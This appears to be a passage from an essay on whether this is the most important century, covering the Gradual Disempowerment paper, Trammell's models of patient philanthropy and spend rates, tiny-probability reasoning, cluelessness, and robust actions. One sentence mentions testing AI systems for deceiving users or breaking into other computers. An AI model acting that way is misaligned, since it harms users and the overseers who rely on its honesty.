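*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, doesn't fit neatly on either side. It describes how humanity could lose control of its future without a coup, a war or an AI that plots against it. Governments, businesses and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight, buy things and take part. If AI could do these things better and more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to do what people want.

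A company might replace its managers with AI because its rivals had, and a country might automate its army for the same reason. Each decision could be sensible and voluntary. As AI companies grew richer, they could press for laws that suited them, which would make it harder for voters to slow the process. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss this process as one form of "value erosion", in which competition gradually destroys things worth keeping.

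Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose their influence, which they call an existential catastrophe. That places their paper in the literature on disaster, but most of the problems they describe are about who holds power and whom institutions serve. Aligned AI might not prevent these problems, because each system could do exactly what its owner wanted while people as a whole lost control.

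The most doubtful part of the paper's argument is its assumption that institutions respond mainly to what they need. Pensioners do little paid work but have a lot of political influence because they vote. Citizens who own shares in AI companies might also keep some economic power after they stop working. But governments funded by oil often listen less to their people than governments that depend on taxes. If a government got most of its revenue from a few AI companies, voters might find it very hard to win new rights, so they would do better to secure those rights while the government still depends on their work.

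## How to act when the claim is uncertain

A donor who isn't sure whether this is the most important century still has to decide whether to give money away now or keep it for later. The economist Philip Trammell has studied this choice in the most detail. His paper *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020) considers how a patient donor should divide spending between the present and the future. In his basic model, the good a donor does in any year depends on how much they spend, how quickly extra spending becomes less useful, and how good that year's opportunities are, which MacAskill calls "influentialness".

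### Investing for two hundred years

Patient philanthropy means investing money for decades or centuries before giving it away. At a real return of 5% a year, $1,000 becomes about $17 million in 200 years.

That assumes the fund survives. In *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to...* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), Trammell very tentatively guesses that about 0.5% of such funds are seized or drift from their founders' aims each year, based on a quick look at foundations and religious orders that were meant to last. If the risk is 1% a year, a fund has only a 13% chance of lasting 200 years (0.99²⁰⁰), so most such funds would end with nothing, though the expected multiple would still be about 2,300, down from about 17,000.

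The world will probably also be much richer by then, so MacAskill suggests measuring the fund as a share of the world economy. If the fund grows one percentage point a year faster than the economy, its share becomes about seven times as large in 200 years, before any losses. A 1% yearly risk of loss cancels almost all of that gain.

Whether a fund's absolute size or its share of the world's wealth matters more depends on what the money is for. If lifesaving medicine costs the same in 200 years, a donor with 2,300 times as much money can buy 2,300 times as much of it. But if the donor wants to influence the constitution of a future world government, the fund's share matters more, because rivals will be richer too.

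Trammell uses land to illustrate the case for patience. A 100-year lease costs about 90% as much as buying the land outright, so someone could buy a plot for $100,000, lease it out for a century for $90,000, and have the use of the land after that for a net cost of $10,000. Most people care so little about the distant future that a patient donor can buy a stake in it cheaply.

He also points out that uncertainty about returns favours saving. An equal chance of earning 0% or 10% a year for 200 years multiplies a fund about 95 million times on average, far more than a guaranteed 5% would. But almost all of that average comes from the 10% case, which is implausible because a $1 billion fund would grow to about $190 quadrillion. Governments would probably tax or seize the fund long before then. Islamic charitable trusts called waqfs came to own more than a tenth of the economy in places such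 as Egypt and the Ottoman Empire, but many eventually lost their property.

A fund can also follow its founder's instructions for too long. ScotsCare, a charity for poor Scots in London, is about 400 years old and may now have more money than those Scots need.

In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard (2025) objects that instead of saving money to give later, a donor could give it to poor people today and let them invest it themselves. This is a good objection to saving money for the world's poor, because a donor needs a strong reason to overrule them if they would rather spend it now. It doesn't apply to preventing extinction, since nobody can give money to people who don't exist yet.

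### How much to spend each year

Trammell thinks even patient donors should spend some of their money rather than save it all. If each doubling of spending does the same amount of extra good, and the present is a typical time, they should spend a share each year equal to the yearly chance that the money will become useless, whether through extinction, theft or a change in the fund's aims. If these risks add up to 1% a year, they should spend 1% a year.

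Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, gives a more general formula for someone who is the only one paying:

share to spend each year = (rγ − r + δ) ÷ γ

Here r is the rate of return, δ is the rate at which future spending counts for less (in this case because of the risk of loss), and γ measures how quickly extra spending becomes less useful. With a 5% return and a 1% risk of loss, the formula gives 1% if γ is 1, and 3% if γ is 2. If γ is 0.5, the result is negative, so there is no best plan, because waiting longer would always do more good.

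MacAskill counts the chance of extinction or lock-in as part of δ, because either could make saved money useless. To see how much this matters, suppose γ is 1, the ordinary risk of loss is 1% a year, and there may also be a disaster or lock-in during the next ten years. Trammell's model then gives these results:

| Situation over the next ten years | Share of the fund to set aside for those years |
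|---|---|
| A typical decade | 10% |
| 20% chance of extinction or lock-in | 11% |
| 80% chance of extinction or lock-in | 21% |
| 20% chance, and spending in this decade is ten times as valuable | 54% |

A 20% chance that everything will be settled within ten years barely changes a donor's spending plan, because there's still an 80% chance that the money will be useful for a long time. The plan changes much more if spending could do unusual good before then. So a donor needs to know whether money can improve the outcome, as well as whether transformative AI is likely by 2035.

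Trammell said in 2020 that donors should spend a lot now if transformative AI is likely soon, but that AI could also make saving more attractive, for example by raising returns or helping institutions keep to their original aims. At the time he leaned towards saving more, but thought there was about a one-in-three chance that within five years he would wish he had advised people to save less.

### What other donors are doing

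The best plan also depends on when other donors give. In the simplest version of Trammell's 2024 model, two donors care about the same cause but one is more patient. The impatient donor pays for everything at first, and the patient donor does so later. If the patient donor gave early, the impatient one would give less.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organisation, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to AI safety work in 2024. It has since increased its giving and sped up its decisions because transformative AI may arrive soon. Cari Tuna, who funds it with her husband Dustin Moskovitz, told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that they are approaching "a spend-down rate". A patient donor therefore has less reason to pay for projects that Coefficient Giving would support anyway, though it may leave some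 good projects unfunded.

Many people with new AI fortunes are waiting for a different reason. Fortune (2026) reports that most of them will use donor-advised funds, which let people claim a tax deduction now and decide later where the money goes. That gives them time to learn, but waiting only because choosing is hard isn't patient philanthropy.

### Waiting to learn

In MacAskill's example, one donor has a 60% chance of choosing well and a later donor has an 80% chance, so the later donor's better information is worth 0.2 units of good. If there's a 10% chance that the later donor will be too late to do anything, waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is still better than the 0.6 from acting now. If that chance is 40%, waiting is worth only 0.48. The two options are equally good when the chance is 25%.

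This leaves out any investment growth, which would favour waiting. It also treats the choice as all or nothing, but a donor could spend a year studying the problem and get some of the benefit of waiting with much less risk of being late.

Trammell imagines a fund that will spend its money in 100 years and needs to answer a question that will take 20 years to research. The fund could start that research in year 80, when it would have far more money. But it first has to research whether to wait at all, because an answer in year 80 would be useless if the fund should have spent everything in year 5.

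### Whether a false alarm is cheap

Some people argue that we should act as if the hinge of history hypothesis were true even if it's probably false. They reason that if this is the decisive time and we save our money, we may lose the best chance anyone will ever have, whereas if we spend it too early, people may still have thousands of years to save for the decisive time.

Whether it is better to spend money now or save it depends on how much good the savings would do later. Suppose that spending a sum now does 100 units of good if this is the decisive time and 1 unit if it isn't. Saving it does no good if this is the decisive time, because the money arrives too late, and 7 units if it isn't, as might happen if the fund's share of the world economy grew sevenfold. Spending is then better if the chance that this is the decisive time is above about 6%. If the saved money would do 2,300 units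 of good instead of 7, the threshold rises to about 96%.

So the argument can't show that we should act on the claim regardless of how likely it is. It is strongest when people have little to gain by waiting. But if every generation could use it to justify acting now, nobody would save anything, and there would be no fund to pay for the response when the decisive time came.

A false alarm can do harm beyond wasting money. If people wrongly convince a government that whoever builds powerful AI first will rule the world, the government may start a dangerous race. People may also ignore the next warning from anyone who raised a false one.

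### Tiny chances of enormous value

The stakes seem so high that even a tiny chance that the claim is true might justify acting on it. If a trillion trillion people could live in the future, raising humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point would save 10²² lives in expectation. Suppose we could do this only if the claim is true, and we give it MacAskill's prior of one in a million trillion. The expected benefit is still 10,000 lives. On this reasoning, the evidence hardly matters, because we would have a strong case for acting before looking at any.

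This should make us suspicious of the reasoning, especially since patient donors can use it too. MacAskill's point that a very long-lived fund might own much of the world gives them a reason to save everything, however unlikely the fund is to survive. A donor who lets tiny chances decide everything could end up spending all their money or none of it, depending on which remote possibility they have in mind.

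MacAskill says that nobody has a good theory of how to handle such cases. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas's *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* shows why it's hard. In their example, you are about to die, but you have a ticket for one more year of happy life. You can swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of ten years, which seems well worth doing, then swap that one for a slightly lower chance of a hundred years, and so on. After 50,000 swaps, each of which looked sensible, your chance of getting anything is less than one in 10²¹. To avoid this result, you have to refuse some swap that offers ten times as much for a slightly higher risk, or accept that each ticket can be better than the one before it even though the last is worse than the first.

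In *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky says he is "not really sure" that many of his conclusions would still follow if there were only a 0.1% chance that this is the most important century. He and his colleagues base their decisions on the belief that there is a really good chance it is.

A 0.1% chance is too large for these puzzles to apply. People buy insurance against less likely events, and governments should prepare for a disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. But a single donor also has to consider the chance that their own gift will make the difference. If that chance is one in a million assuming the claim is true, the overall chance is one in a billion, and it's much less clear whether to trust an expected-value calculation.

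### How far to trust a long argument

The claim that there is a good chance this is the most important century depends on a long argument. If the argument has five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

In practice the steps of the argument won't be independent. If AI can automate research, for example, growth is probably also more likely to speed up. Suppose there are five steps, each with an 80% chance of being true. If each later step has a 95% chance given that the earlier ones are true, the whole argument has about a 65% chance. If the steps are all true or all false together, it has an 80% chance. But if no two steps can be false at once, the argument always fails, because the five 20% chances of a false step add up to 100%.

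Other arguments may also support the same conclusion. Engineered diseases or nuclear war could make this century decisive even if AI turns out to be unimportant. If two independent arguments each have a 33% chance of being right, there is about a 55% chance that at least one is. Multiplying the probabilities of one argument's steps is therefore a useful check on overconfidence, but it doesn't tell us how likely the conclusion is.

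Trammell's *But Have They Engaged with the Arguments?* describes how people who accept an argument can overlook evidence against it. Imagine that 1,000 people read a five-step argument and a fifth of those remaining give up at each step. About 330 accept the conclusion. They can truthfully say that 80% of the people who considered any particular objection rejected it, so every sceptic will seem to them to be making an elementary mistake. If they only consider objections one at a time, they miss the evidence that two-thirds of the original readers objected to some step.

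One critic of Karnofsky's series, who read drafts of the posts at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thinks it makes this problem worse. Karnofsky never sets out a test for comparing the importance of two centuries, so nobody can show that this one fails it. The critic also objects to how often Karnofsky calls his claims "wild", which may disarm sceptical readers and attract people who like exciting ideas. Vivid details can make a story feel more plausible even though each one makes it less likely to be true. Vague work can also escape criticism for a long time, because anyone who wants to refute it must first make it precise.

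The complaint about definitions is largely right. Karnofsky's two meanings of "most important century" help a little, but the main claim is very hard to test if the series could be right about something important even when that claim is false. The complaint about rigour is less fair to the project as a whole, because the posts summarise long technical reports that critics can check.

Karnofsky defends publishing the argument before it was rigorous by pointing out that Open Philanthropy was already basing decisions about large amounts of money on conversations, whiteboards and unpublished documents. He found that unhealthy, and wanted the reasoning in a form that sceptics could read and attack. This is a good reason to publish early. It has worked to some extent, since critics have found real weaknesses, but publication doesn't make the argument itself stronger.

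MacAskill complained in his chapter that the arguments that we live at the hinge of history mostly weren't based on data, trend extrapolation, or well-understood mechanisms. Measurements of AI have since given the claim about timing a much better basis. The arguments about steering the change and making the results last are still mostly informal, so confidence in the timing shouldn't make us more confident in them.

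### Not knowing what helps

Even someone who is sure that this decade matters may have no idea what to do about it. Philosophers call this problem *cluelessness*. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in 100 BC who spares a pregnant woman, not knowing that she is an ancestor of Hitler. Almost everything we do affects who meets whom and which children are born, so the largest effects of an action may be impossible to foresee.

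Hilary Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that some uncertainty about an act's effects needn't worry us. Helping someone across the road might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might not helping, and we have no reason to think either more likely. She thinks the problem is much harder when we have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and can't tell which are stronger.

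Warning politicians about powerful AI might persuade them to require safety tests, or to build it before their rivals do. Funding safety research might prevent an accident, or it might make AI more useful and so speed up its development. Being unable to measure these effects doesn't mean they cancel out.

On Trammell's account, a time is influential only if small actions can change the outcome and people can predict how. If the future is so chaotic that a butterfly could change it, nobody can deliberately improve it. MacAskill warns that if we are badly enough mistaken about morality, even our best-intended efforts may be doing harm.

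Cluelessness about long-run effects is a reason to value learning, but it doesn't settle whether to spend now or save. A donor who can't predict the effects of a grant today can't predict what trustees will do with the money in 200 years either, though the trustees should know more. Ordinary charity has the same problem, because saving a child's life changes who will be born for centuries. But people who give to save children can justify it by the benefit to the child, while someone who acts only for the sake of the distant future can't.

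### What makes sense either way

Some actions are worthwhile only if the next few years are decisive. Examples include spending a whole endowment within a decade, quitting a nearly finished medical degree to work on AI, and devoting scarce diplomatic effort to a treaty about who may claim other stars. If the claim is false, the endowment is gone, the student has lost years of training, and the diplomats could have worked on something more pressing.

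Other actions would be useful even if this is not the most important century. A system that detects new diseases early could prevent human extinction, and it would also help stop ordinary epidemics. Reliable communication between nuclear powers makes an accidental war less likely. Companies should test whether their AI systems deceive users or break into other computers, even if those systems never transform the economy.

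Actions that do good whether or not the claim is true aren't always the best choice. Suppose a disease-detection project does 10 units of good either way, while an AI project does 100 if the claim is true and 2 if it's false. The AI project is better in expectation if the claim has more than about an 8% chance of being true. At a 20% chance, it does about 22 units of expected good, so someone who funds only disease detection gives up more than half of that to be certain of 10.

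Whether an action can be undone matters too. Trammell points out that it's easier to spend money you have saved than to get back money you have spent. A student can often take a year off and return, and a country can repeal a law that turns out to be unnecessary. But waiting can also be irreversible, since a donor who misses the chance to prevent extinction can't correct the mistake later.

### The Call to Vigilance

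Karnofsky ends his series with a post named *Call to Vigilance* instead of the usual call to action, because he thinks it's too unclear which actions would help and which would do harm. He asks readers who find his arguments convincing to take whatever clearly helpful actions they can now, and otherwise to put themselves in a better position to act when the time comes. He doesn't want them to rush into doing something and then move on.

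For example, an economist might learn how AI companies work, or a civil servant might move to a department that deals with technology or national security. Readers can also get to know people working on these problems. Most of this would be useful even if transformative AI took decades to arrive, and it is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a career.

In an earlier post he lists four kinds of work he considers helpful now: research on alignment, research on the big strategic questions, making governments more peaceful and humane, and spreading these ideas. He chose them because they seem useful both to people who mainly want caution and to people who mainly worry about who develops AI first. If the whole claim is false, more humane governments would still be good, but research on how to manage an intelligence explosion might have no use.

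Donors can be vigilant too. Giving What We Can's *Founders Pledge* describes the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which invests donations and holds them as an "emergency fund" until an exceptional opportunity to protect humanity's future arises. Such opportunities are hard to recognize. Trammell thought the COVID pandemic was not one, because most of the damage would be over within a few years and governments were already willing to spend heavily on it. A slower change with permanent effects might get much less attention.

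Some work also has to start before the emergency. A fund can hire people quickly, but it can't give them ten years of experience or make a long experiment finish early. If AI takes over AI research in 2030, the people best able to make that go well will mostly be those who started learning about it before they knew whether they would be needed.
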